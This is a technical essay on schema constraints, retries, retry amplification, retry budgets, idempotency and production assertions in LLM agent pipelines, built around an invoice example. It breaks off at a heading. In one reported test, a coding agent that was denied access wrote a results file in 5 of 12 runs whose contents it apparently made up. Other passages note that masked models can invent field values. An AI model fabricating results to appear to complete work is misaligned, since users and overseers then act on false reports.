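The other premise, that the reasoning stays the same, fails when the schema also constrains the reasoning. The effect on accuracy then depends on which lines of reasoning the schema removes. Accuracy falls to zero if it removes every line that leads to the right answer, and is perfect if it leaves only those. A real schema usually removes some lines that lead to right answers and some that lead to wrong ones, so theory can't predict the effect. Forcing replies to begin with "Let's think step by step" is a mild constraint and generally helped, but it still lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6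 points.

The table compares two methods on the letters task, both with a mask. In the first, the model reasons in a field of a JSON record. In the second, it reasons freely and the mask applies only to a short JSON answer at the end.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
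| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

The prompts differed as well as the masks, so the gaps are not due to masking alone. The combined effect matters most to a developer choosing between the methods, and it was very large for two of these models and small for the other two. Qwen3 8B did slightly better inside JSON.

### Choosing what to constrain

For the invoice pipeline, the safest arrangement is to let the model reason about the document in ordinary text and enforce a schema only on the record it passes to the next step. This doesn't require a second call, because the mask can be switched on partway through a reply, once the model produces a chosen trigger token. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed this method, and in the later experiments it added fewer than 15 tokens. Ray also recommends reasoning before applying the schema. In a small trial with four models, reasoning first and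 formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% for a schema with only an answer field.

A strict schema for the final record does little harm only if it allows every true answer, including "not stated" and "more than one". A rule that would occasionally reject a correct answer if checked after generation can make the model invent a value if imposed as a mask during generation, and an invented value is harder to find. If the developer is unsure about a rule, it is therefore safer to check it after generation. A rigid template for the reasoning needs to be tested on the particular model, since the resulting loss of accuracy ranges from none to most of it.

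A schema can ensure that the total extracted from an invoice is a number, but not that it matches the number on the page. The check that net and tax add up to the total still has to run afterwards, as does any comparison with the order. After a team adds a mask, it will log fewer rejections whether or not the answers have improved. Ray therefore recommends tracking the share of outputs that are valid but wrong, which requires comparing a sample of valid records with the original invoices.

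## What a retry does to a rejected output

When a check rejects a finished output, a pipeline often asks the model for another one, which it can do in three ways. A repeat sends the same request again and relies on the model to write something different. A re-ask adds the rejected output and the check's error message to the prompt. A fresh start removes the failed attempt from the context (the text the model receives with each call), though it may leave a short note about what went wrong.

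The cause of the rejection determines which kind of retry, if any, can work. If a supplier database timed out, a repeat may be enough. If the model wrote a date in the wrong format, a re-ask can specify the right format. If the check requires an order number and the invoice has none, no retry can produce a true answer.

### Random and systematic false rejections

Suppose a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs at random, and the model writes a correct output on every attempt. The chance that the check rejects four attempts in a row is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. In the invoice pipeline, the month's 2,475 false rejections would lead to about 2,600 extra model calls, and the check would reject all four attempts at an output about once every three months.

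Now suppose the check always rejects the same 5%, such as identifiers for suppliers whose names begin with a digit. All four attempts at each one fail, so the pipeline makes 7,425 extra calls a month and still has 2,475 outputs it can't use. The false rejection rate is 5% in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether retries will help.

If all invoices are equally difficult and the check's errors are random, about 94% of second attempts pass. A much lower rate means that the check keeps rejecting certain correct outputs or that the model keeps getting certain invoices wrong. Someone has to read a sample of the rejected outputs to find out which.

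Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, regard false rejections as the lesser problem, because a program can keep generating samples until a correct one passes. They add that a check might reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. The SWE-bench test that required a function named `get_annotation` came close to doing this, since more attempts would help only if the model guessed that name.

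Retries can do harm when a rule rejects every correct output for an invoice, because only wrong outputs can pass. The risk is small if each retry simply repeats the original request. If 1% of attempts are wrong and 10% of those pass, four attempts have a 0.4% chance of delivering a wrong output. A re-ask is riskier because it sends the model an error message that prompts it to change a correct answer, as happened with Digibee's validator.

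### Why retries let more wrong outputs through

Retries also give a wrong output more chances to pass. Suppose the model misreads a badly scanned invoice 90% of the time, and the check catches 90% of wrong outputs but also rejects 5% of correct ones. On a single attempt, the pipeline accepts a correct output 9.5% of the time, accepts a wrong one 9% of the time, and rejects the output the other 81.5% of the time. If it retries until an output passes, the accepted output is wrong 49% of the time (9 ÷ 18.5).

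| Attempts allowed | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 42.4% | 12.9% |
| No limit | 51.4% | 48.6% | 0% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If s is the chance that an attempt passes the check, and a is the chance that it passes and is correct, then with up to N attempts

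chance of delivering a correct output = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passing outputs that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts can therefore bring the success rate on this invoice closer to 51.4%, but exceeding that requires a better check or a better model.

Over a month, the effect of retries depends on how errors are distributed across invoices. At one step of the invoice pipeline, 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and 10 of those pass the check. If every invoice has the same 1% error rate, allowing four attempts raises the number of wrong outputs that pass only to about 11. If instead 100 difficult invoices each have a 90% error rate and the rest have 0.1%, the average is still 1% and 10 wrong outputs still pass on the first attempt, but 28 pass when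 four attempts are allowed. In that case, a false acceptance rate measured on single attempts would badly underestimate the errors that reach the next step.

The value of extra attempts depends on the cost of an error. On the 100 difficult invoices, going from one attempt to four saves about 37 accountant reviews, or about $560 at $15 each. It also lets through 18 more wrong payments, which cost about $3,600 at $200 each.

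Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in code generation. For each short Python problem, they accepted the first solution that passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set. The rate of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. When they assumed that a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free. At lower ratios of harm to benefit, the best limit varied widely between models.

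They also found that accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and found that it rises with the model's ability. Across 17 models on the same kind of problem, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model makes far fewer errors, but its errors are harder to detect. A team that upgrades its model should therefore measure again how often its check passes wrong solutions.

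How strict a check should be also depends on how many attempts the pipeline allows. Iyengar analyzed stored attempts by a coding agent at 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with a model scoring each patch. When the agent had one attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected about 23% of the correct patches. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. The share of resolved issues counts a rejected patch the same as a wrong one, so a filter can't raise it when there is only one attempt. A pipeline in which wrong outputs do serious harm may still need a strict check in that case.

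### How many attempts each step needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how many attempts are enough for a chain of steps. Their procedure checks each step's result, retries only the step that failed and keeps the first result that passes. If every attempt at a step fails, the whole task stops.

Let N be the number of steps and δ the acceptable chance of failure for the whole task. Let h be the lowest chance that an attempt passes its check when all earlier results are correct. The designer reserves a share c of δ for wrong results that pass. The task then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if each step may make

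R = (1 ÷ h) × ln(N ÷ ((1 − c) × δ))

attempts, rounded up, and if no more than cδ ÷ N of the results accepted at each step are wrong.

For the invoice pipeline, N is 5 and h is 94%. With δ at 5% and c at one half, the formula gives six attempts per step. The check must also keep errors among accepted results below 0.5%, and it does, at about 0.1%. Six is a conservative number, because multiplying the probabilities directly shows that two attempts per step give a 98% chance of a fully correct run, compared with 74% if the pipeline stops at the first rejection.

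A high retry limit need not lead to many attempts. Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 steps and up to 12 attempts at each, which allows 1,200 attempts in all. If half of all attempts pass, the expected total is below 200.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Attempts at a step must be independent and equally likely to succeed, which rules out re-asks, where a rejected attempt influences the next one. Attempts must also have a minimum chance of passing. If the check always rejects the correct outputs for an invoice, no number of attempts is enough. On the badly scanned invoice, nearly half of the accepted results are wrong, so the condition on errors fails however many attempts the step has. The paper's experiments did not test the guarantee.

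### Whether a failed attempt spoils the next one

In a re-ask, the model sees its own failed attempt, which may lead it to repeat the mistake. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this as contamination of the context. The first attempt succeeds with probability p0, and each attempt after a failure succeeds with a lower probability, p1. The chance of success within K attempts is then

p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K − 1)]

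Yang applies the model to a coding agent from the company Verdent that resolved 76.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. If attempts were independent and all issues equally difficult, it would resolve 98.6% within three attempts, but the reported figure was 81.2%. Setting p1 to 11.3% reproduces that figure, which would mean that after a failure, the next attempt is about a seventh as likely to succeed as the first.

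The agreement is not evidence for the model, because Yang calculated p1 from the same 81.2%. With one free parameter and one figure to match, a good fit was certain. It is also unclear whether contamination could have occurred, because Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't say that later attempts saw the earlier ones.

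Differences in difficulty between issues explain the figures equally well. Suppose there is no contamination, and the agent can never resolve 18.8% of the issues but resolves each of the others on 93.7% of attempts. It would then resolve 76.1% of all issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. For some of the issues it never resolves, the benchmark's faulty tests may be rejecting correct fixes.

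Results for two other agents in Yang's paper support this explanation. Both agents started fresh on every attempt, so earlier failures could not affect later attempts, yet they fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts. USEagent resolved 49.5% of issues within five attempts, against a predicted 86.7%, and OpenHands resolved 44.1%, against 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty but does not allow for it in Verdent's case. Iyengar reports the same pattern for a small Llama model that solved 27% of mathematics problems per attempt on average. If the problems were equally hard, that average would imply 96% solved within ten attempts. Their actual solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

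Better evidence of contamination comes from experiments that change what the agent remembers. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 82 long engineering tasks. After each rejected submission, a program named the first requirement that the work did not meet. The agent then continued from where it was, restarted with the original files and notes on its earlier failures, or rewound to an earlier point, which restored both its files and its context and added a summary of what had gone wrong. The table gives the share of tasks completed, including results on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0.

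| After a rejection | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Restarting helped on the first set of tasks and hurt on the second. It discards completed work along with mistakes. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. One agent overwrote the files by running a program in the wrong mode and, continuing without a restart, could not recreate them exactly. Restarting brought the files back but lost the repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. Rewinding to just before the mistake kept the repairs and restored the files.

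Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the rewind procedure one at a time. When they restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 65.9%. This isolates the effect that Yang's model assumes. When they restored the context but gave the agent no summary of the failure, success fell further, to 51.2%, which shows that the old transcript contained useful information even though keeping it did harm. The researchers designed the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that are hard to undo, which favors rewinding. On Terminal-Bench, rewinding's advantage over continuing was 4.4 points, compared with 25.6 on their own tasks.

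Small models show a similar pattern. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested models with up to 1.7 billion parameters just after a failed tool call. According to the summary in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), a record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. Replacing the record with a short description of the failure removed 76% of that effect, while clearing the failed attempt entirely led to the most repeats.

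Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this always beneficial, but that conclusion depends on the assumption in Yang's model that a failed attempt can only do harm. Woo and colleagues inserted failures into real coding sessions and found that one AI model chose the correct next action in 57.8% of cases when the failed call stayed in its context and in 45.6% when it did not, with the same explanatory note both times. For a second AI model, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A short account of the failure is therefore a safer default than either the full transcript or nothing.

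### When an error message helps

A re-ask works only if the model can act on the message. Woo and colleagues distinguish temporary errors, which call for repeating the same request, from errors the model can fix by changing a value and errors it can't fix. Models often failed to tell these apart. After a temporary error, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

The researchers moved the error into a new user message and added one sentence on how to respond, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." In the real coding sessions, this raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points for each of the two models tested. The effect on finished tasks was less consistent. On one benchmark, an automatic version raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it had no measurable effect on another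 benchmark.

The automatic version used fixed rules to decide which kind of error had occurred. On the benchmark where it helped, it gave the right guidance for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. If wrong guidance leads the model to repeat a request that has already sent a payment, the supplier may be paid twice.

Errors that the model can't fix are the most dangerous to retry. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused it access. Without guidance on what to do, the agent kept sending requests, and in 5 of 12 runs it wrote a results file whose contents it must have made up. When a message told it that retrying could not help and that it should report the problem, it did so in all 12 runs.

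More specific messages sometimes help when the model can fix the error. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ray and Goyal in which external checks examined an agent's proposed actions. When the feedback listed the permitted alternatives, one model repaired its action in 36 of 50 tasks, up from 14. They also cite a study of database queries in which the database's raw error messages worked about as well as more detailed feedback. A list of alternatives probably matters most when the model can't tell from the error what the check would accept, as with `888_7th_avenue`.

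A retry message doesn't help if the task is beyond the model. Banu (2026), in *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture*, had a model with 8 billion parameters fix ten bugs in Python projects under three setups, for a total of 30 submissions. Each answer had to be a diff, a text format that lists the lines to remove and add. When a program rejected an answer, it sent the model one more prompt that quoted the answer and gave the specific reason for the rejection. Banu had expected this retry to fix 20% to 40% of rejected answers, but it fixed none. In 26 of the 30 cases, the final answer contained no diff. Only the other four had the kind of fault that the messages could help correct, a wrong line count.

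This result comes from one small model with a single retry, and Banu expects that stronger models, which make only occasional formatting mistakes, may benefit from retries. Claude Haiku's recovery from code fences in Verma's pipeline is consistent with this. A log of rejection reasons can show whether retries are helping. If the reason changes or disappears after a re-ask, the model is responding to the messages. If the same reason returns every time, more attempts will mostly add cost, and the fault may lie in the rule, the input or the model's ability.

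## How retries multiply across a pipeline

Even a limit of three or four attempts can produce many requests, because it usually applies to only one part of a program, and the limits multiply when several parts retry the same failure. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives the standard example. A user's action passes through code in the browser, a frontend and a backend before it reaches a database. If each of the three layers makes up to four attempts, one action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database requests. Engineers call this retry amplification. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example in which five layers with three tries each multiply the load by 243.

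### The layers of an agent

An agent pipeline can have four layers that retry:

- The client library sends requests over the network and repeats those that time out.
- The tool wrapper calls a service for the model and may repeat the call after an error.
- The step validator checks the model's output and re-asks if it fails.
- The planner, a model or program that decides what to do next, may rerun a failed step or start the task again.

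With three attempts at each layer, a broken service could receive 81 calls for one invoice. The failure can change form on the way up, giving each layer a plausible reason to try again. If the supplier database is down, the client library gets a timeout and the tool wrapper returns an error message to the model. The model then writes a record with no supplier, the validator rejects it, and the planner receives a failed step.

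A rejected output involves fewer layers, because it arrives in a successful network response and gives the client library and the tool wrapper nothing to retry. But a planner may repeat much more than the step that failed. Suppose the check on the last of the five invoice steps always rejects a certain invoice. With four attempts at that step, a run takes eight model calls instead of five. If the planner restarts the invoice after each failed run, up to a limit of three runs, the invoice takes 24 calls. For 500 such invoices a month, the validator's retries alone would add 1,500 calls, and the retries and reruns together would add 9,500.

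Amplification reaches its maximum only when every attempt fails. The table assumes that each layer makes up to four attempts and that calls fail independently.

| Chance that a call fails | Average calls with one layer | Average calls with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

When half of all calls fail, the lowest layer still succeeds within four attempts 94% of the time, so the other layers rarely need to retry. Stacking retries therefore adds few calls when retrying works, but many when it can't. A rule that always rejects a correct output belongs in the bottom row, though with fewer layers.

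### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can also keep a service down. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers send them again a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and in the next second it rejects 300. First attempts make up a shrinking share of its work. If it crashes, its traffic moves to other servers and may overload them too.

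The overload may continue even after demand falls. Suppose users now send only 9,000 requests a second, but nearly all of them time out and the program tries each one four times. The server receives up to 36,000 requests a second, more than three times its capacity. If it spends its time on requests that have already timed out, almost nothing succeeds and the retries continue. This is a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. Google warns that operators may have to cut traffic drastically to escape one. If crashes have left only 10% of the servers healthy, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second may recover only when traffic falls to about 1,000.

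Google reports that this pattern has contributed to several cascading failures. An engineer's account on DZone, a website for software developers, describes a smaller case at an unnamed company. An inventory service slowed from 0.2 to about 1.2 seconds for its slowest 1% of requests. The program that called it began timing out and retrying, and so did the layer above. One user click turned into 9 to 27 calls, and the company had a partial outage. The original slowdown may still have been under way during the outage, so the account is better evidence of amplification than of a metastable failure.

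An agent can cause a similar problem without any other users. A post on tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that retries after reaching its rate limit. The retries count toward the same limit, so the agent can use up the user's whole token allowance without completing any work.

### Backoff and jitter

The usual first defence is exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula that Amazon's cloud-computing business uses in its client libraries:

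delay = random number from 0 to 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (base delay × 2^r)

Here r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base delay is 50 milliseconds for temporary faults and one second for throttling, when a service refuses requests because the client has sent too many. The first three retries of a throttled request therefore wait up to one, two and four seconds. AWS made these rules the default on November 10, 2026, although availability varies between its libraries.

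The random number is called jitter. Without it, a thousand clients that fail at the same moment would all retry together and might overload the service again. Programmers often leave it out. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry configurations in 23 of them. Only one configuration used jitter, and 35 retried with no delay. The researchers also examined 30 of the projects where the search had found no retry code, and ten of them did have some.

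Brooker (2022) explains that backoff reduces load when each client sends one request after another, because a waiting client sends less. When new clients keep arriving, they send requests regardless of how many others are waiting, so backoff only delays the load. By the same reasoning, backoff would reduce the load from a pipeline that handles one invoice at a time, but not from a service that starts a new agent for every user request.

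### Caps, retry budgets and circuit breakers

A cap on attempts limits the load that one request can add. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a limit of three attempts per request. If a data center is rejecting most requests, this still lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level. Google therefore adds a retry budget that lets each client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which limits traffic to about 1.1 times the normal level.

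AWS's libraries limit retries with a similar budget, counted in tokens. A client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for each retry after a temporary fault, or 5 after throttling. If the retry succeeds, the client gets those tokens back, and each request that succeeds the first time adds one token, up to the maximum of 500. When the tokens run out, the library returns errors immediately. In a complete outage, a client can therefore make only 35 retries.

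When the error rate of a service passes a threshold, a circuit breaker stops all calls to it for a set time, including first attempts. Engineers at Amazon found that circuit breakers were hard to test and could make recovery much slower, because they switch a system between two very different ways of working. The engineers prefer to limit retries with tokens.

Mehan and Saluja propose a retry budget that changes with the state of the system. It begins at 20% of normal traffic. Every second, the program halves the budget if more than 30% of recent requests have failed or the service signals that it is overloaded. If fewer than 5% have failed, the program instead raises the budget by ten percentage points, up to the original 20%.

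An adaptive retry budget was compared with other methods in a simulated chain of five services, each running at half its capacity. In the most severe scenario, 60% of requests failed at three of the services. The success rate was 55.4% with no retries, 41.5% with up to three retries per layer and 54.9% with the adaptive budget. A circuit breaker did about as well as the adaptive budget and is simpler to build.

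A team must tune five settings for the adaptive budget, compared with one for a fixed budget, and services have to agree on the overload signal. Mehan and Saluja concede that the extra work may not be worthwhile for a team whose software already supports fixed budgets. In their three simulated scenarios, the adaptive budget limited the harm from retries but never did better than making no retries.

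Tests on real systems are needed to confirm how much harm ordinary retries do. Retries raised the load by a factor of 1.34, far below the upper bound of 10.3 from the researchers' formula. A service running at half its capacity could absorb that increase unless the requests arrived in bursts.

### Which layer should retry

Amazon and Google both recommend retrying at one layer, but they differ on which one. Google says only the layer directly above the failure should retry. If that doesn't work, it passes up an error that means "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above don't retry either. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) advises services lower in the stack to retry once at most and leave the rest to higher layers. The article in the Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at a single point for operations that use few resources, but warns that retrying at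 the top can waste work that lower layers have already done.

That waste is larger in an agent, because a planner's rerun may repeat several model calls. Google's rule therefore seems the better fit. The client library should retry a timeout, and the step validator, which has the error message, should retry a rejected output. The lower layer should report to the planner that it has used all its attempts, because a planner that receives only "failed" may restart the whole sequence. tianpan.co recommends at most two or three retries of an operation across the whole stack, so if the client library retries three times, the agent's own loop should not retry.

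### Separate budgets for rejected outputs

Waiting helps an overloaded service because other requests finish in the meantime. It doesn't help with the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which the same rule will still reject an hour later. AWS's libraries never retry a request that a service has rejected as invalid, since an identical copy would fail again. That policy can't be applied unchanged to a model, which can write something different after getting an error message, so asking it again may work.

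| Cause of the failure | What a retry needs | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded service | Time for the service to recover | A few attempts with backoff, within a share of traffic |
| Judge that sometimes rejects a correct output | Another verdict on the same output | One or two reruns of the check, without waiting |
| Fault that the model can correct | A clear error message | One or two re-asks |
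| Rule that no true answer satisfies | A different rule | No retries |
| Action that may already have taken effect | Protection against duplicates | No retries without it |

These limits are starting points, and a team should adjust them using its own logs.

A shared budget would let one kind of failure use up the retries that another needs. AWS calculates that a client's tokens start to run down when about 22% of requests fail because of temporary faults. That figure fits failures that are independent between attempts. A request that fails on all three attempts uses 28 tokens, and each success restores one. If failures always persist, the tokens therefore run down once more than 1 request in 29, or 3.4%, fails. A check that always rejected the same 5% of outputs would then use up a budget of 500 tokens after about 1,100 outputs, leaving the pipeline hardly able to retry network faults.

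If each check has its own retry budget, a strict rule can use up only its own retries. When a budget runs out, the team also knows which rule to examine. They can decide separately what the pipeline should do with the affected outputs.

Rejected outputs can still contribute to an overload because re-asks use the same model service and quota as ordinary requests. A pipeline therefore needs a limit on its total model calls as well as a budget for each kind of failure.

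### Reports of runaway costs

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects public reports of agents that spent more than their users intended. Of the 110 entries, which come from 21 open-source projects, 63 are confirmed incidents. The rest are mainly gaps that developers acknowledged and requests for spending controls. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150 for one user. Another user spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck in a loop while condensing its context.

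Khan attributed 27 of the 110 entries, about a quarter, to retry loops, more than to any other cause. This share is approximate. A second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with Khan (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because some incidents had several causes. The 27 also include entries that are not confirmed incidents. The category covers retries after any kind of failure, so the count doesn't show how many loops began with an overly strict check.

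The catalogue can't show how common overruns are either, because Khan looked for projects with signs of cost problems and searched their reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without those terms, 12 had reports that seemed to qualify, though only one person classified them. Khan also found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but this method would almost inevitably find none, since people rarely report a loss that a working limit prevented.

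### Extra orchestration in ChromaFlow

Adding recovery steps doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) tested an agent on 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and reading files. The original version answered 29 correctly. A version with more planning and recovery steps answered 27, while the number of tracebacks (Python's error reports) in the logs rose from 62 to 141 and the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232.

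The drop in accuracy could easily be chance, since six tasks went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. The rise in errors and cost is clearer, but Mittal changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retries. The number of attempts only rose from 57 to 58, which suggests that most of the extra activity took place within attempts.

Mittal's analysis of the failures fits the distinction between temporary and persistent causes. Retries were harmful when a file path didn't exist or a command failed the same way each time, because they added cost and delay without giving the model new evidence. A later run used one fixed search service, which Mittal confirmed was working before the run began. That run answered 30 tasks correctly, one more than the original version, which is too small a gain to credit to the new controls.

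### Repeating an action that may have taken effect

Sending a payment twice does more harm than reading a document twice. If a request to pay a supplier times out, the payment may never have been sent, may still be in progress, or may have arrived without yet showing in the records, so a lookup that finds no payment doesn't prove that none was sent. The standard protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program attaches to a request. If the service receives the same request with the same key again, it doesn't make the payment a second time.

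*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use such keys correctly. Each model was told that an action, such as creating a software release, had timed out and that a lookup had found no trace of it. The prompt gave the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. The smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 cases. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 cases, chose the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the same invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 cases. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

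The test used four invented tasks with one decision each, so it doesn't predict how often agents duplicate actions in practice. Longer tasks may be harder. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li in which agents could take many steps and the original action sometimes completed late. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of those cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%. But none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

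These results suggest that the program, not the model, should choose the key. A client library retries by resending the same request with the same key, but a planner that reruns the payment step creates a new request. If that request gets a new key, the service would treat it as a second payment. A program can avoid this by deriving the key from the invoice number. Even then, services may accept a key only for a limited time and for an identical request, so a re-ask that changes the amount may lose the protection.

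### Rules for stopping

A cap on attempts at each step doesn't limit a planner that keeps creating new steps. Pipelines therefore also need rules that apply to the whole run.

A no-progress rule stops the run when an attempt produces the same output or the same error as the one before. It quickly ends loops caused by a fixed rule, but misses loops in which the model alternates between two faults or keeps rewriting a text without improving it. It can also stop too early if a flaky judge would have accepted the next attempt. A rule that compares errors would not have stopped Digibee's faulty loop, which continued after the program had passed its test.

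Spending caps limit the loss directly, but many take effect late. Khan tested five existing tools on a retry loop with a two-cent cap, and all five let spending exceed the cap in all 30 runs. Three counted steps, which is a poor measure of cost when some steps are much longer than others. The other two added up the cost after each call, so the call that crossed the limit had already run. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the temperature was zero, so they show how the tools work but not how often they fail.

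Agents that run in parallel can also overspend a shared budget. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents shared 60 units and each call cost 23. All three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69. Reserving the money before each call prevents this, but the program has to estimate the cost. Khan's safe version reserved 31 units per call and so admitted only one agent, although two calls would have cost only 46.

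A spending cap can therefore reject acceptable work, like any other strict check. In a test with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, Khan's program refused 18 tasks with about a fifth of the money unspent, because it reserved more than five times the actual cost. Estimates are less reliable for models that reason before answering, since providers charge for hidden reasoning whose length the program can't predict. A cap per run also doesn't limit total spending across runs. With a cap of $1 per invoice, a fault that affected all 10,000 invoices could still cost $10,000 a month.

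A time limit catches runs that hang, even if they cost little. It works best when every layer uses the same deadline. In an example from Google, a request has 30 seconds and the first server uses seven, so the next server gets 23. Without a shared deadline, a lower layer may keep working on a result that nobody is waiting for. But a fast loop can spend a lot of money before the deadline, and an action that has already started may still take effect after it.

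Time limits also reject some good work. Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable share of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit at the response time that 99.9% of requests meet. If the service then becomes slightly slower, many more requests can cross the limit at once, and their retries slow it further. Google warns that a short deadline can make requests that need more processing fail every time. In the invoice pipeline, those would probably be the longest documents, and retrying them under the same limit would only use more processing time.

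## Whether assertions should stay on in production

Programmers have long argued about whether a released program should still run its assertions, which are checks that can fail only if the program has a bug. In 1973, the computer scientist Tony Hoare ridiculed the practice of checking a program during testing and then removing the checks for real use, comparing it to wearing a life jacket while training on land and taking it off at sea. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer built assertions into the programming language Eiffel as contracts, which state what a function requires from the code that calls it and what the function must deliver.

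Programming languages still differ in how they treat assertions.

| Language | What happens to an assertion |
|---|---|
| C and C++ | It runs unless the developer sets an option called NDEBUG, as many do for release builds |
| Java | It runs only if someone starts the program with an option that enables assertions |
| Python | It runs unless someone starts Python with the `-O` option |
| Rust | `assert!` always runs, while `debug_assert!` normally runs only in debug builds |
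| Zig | It runs in two build modes, and in the other two the compiler assumes that the condition is true |

*You Must Fix Your Asserts* (Cro, 2026) explains that in Zig's two unchecked modes, the compiler skips the test and assumes the asserted condition is true, so it can delete code that would matter only if the condition were false. This can make the program faster, but if the assertion is wrong, the program may run an unrelated branch of its code.

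### What the checks cost

Speed is a common reason for switching assertions off. Baron (2013) explains in *Why debug builds (and assertions) are important* that Mozilla leaves many assertions out of the browser it ships because they would slow it down. Its developers run them in debug builds instead, where a new assertion failure makes a test fail. Regehr reports that Mozilla withdrew one useful check because it reduced performance by 3%. Valgrind's developer, however, keeps all of the memory-error tool's internal checks on, even if they take 5% or 10% of the running time. As a result, Valgrind almost always prints a useful message before it crashes.

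Many assertions only compare two values, and Graham (2017), in *In defence of assertions*, argues that most companies' performance monitoring could not detect the slowdown they cause. Google switched to a hardened version of the C++ standard library, which adds a large group of fast checks, such as whether a program is about to read past the end of a list. Rebert, Shavrick and Yasuda (2024), in *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++*, report that this reduced performance across Google's services by an average of 0.30%.

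A skeptic suggested that the figure might be low only because inefficient code hid the slowdown. Carruth, a Google engineer, replied that it covers the company's whole main production fleet, where a small number of highly optimized services account for most of the load. The figure is an average, however, and a few of Google's workloads slowed by more than 2%, according to wrocpp, a site about C++, in its summary of a paper for the C++ standards committee. According to the same summary, the checks exposed over 1,000 bugs, some in code that had been running for years.

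Google's figure doesn't apply to every assertion. Regehr distinguishes light assertions, which take a small, constant time, from heavy ones. For a list that stores its own length, a light assertion checks that the length is zero when the list is empty, while a heavy one counts every element. Regehr expects developers will usually have to switch off heavy assertions after testing. Even a 2% slowdown can matter in some programs, because it may make them start missing network timeouts. Slowdown is therefore a good reason to remove particular assertions after measuring them, but not to remove all of them.

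### Whether a crash does more harm than continuing

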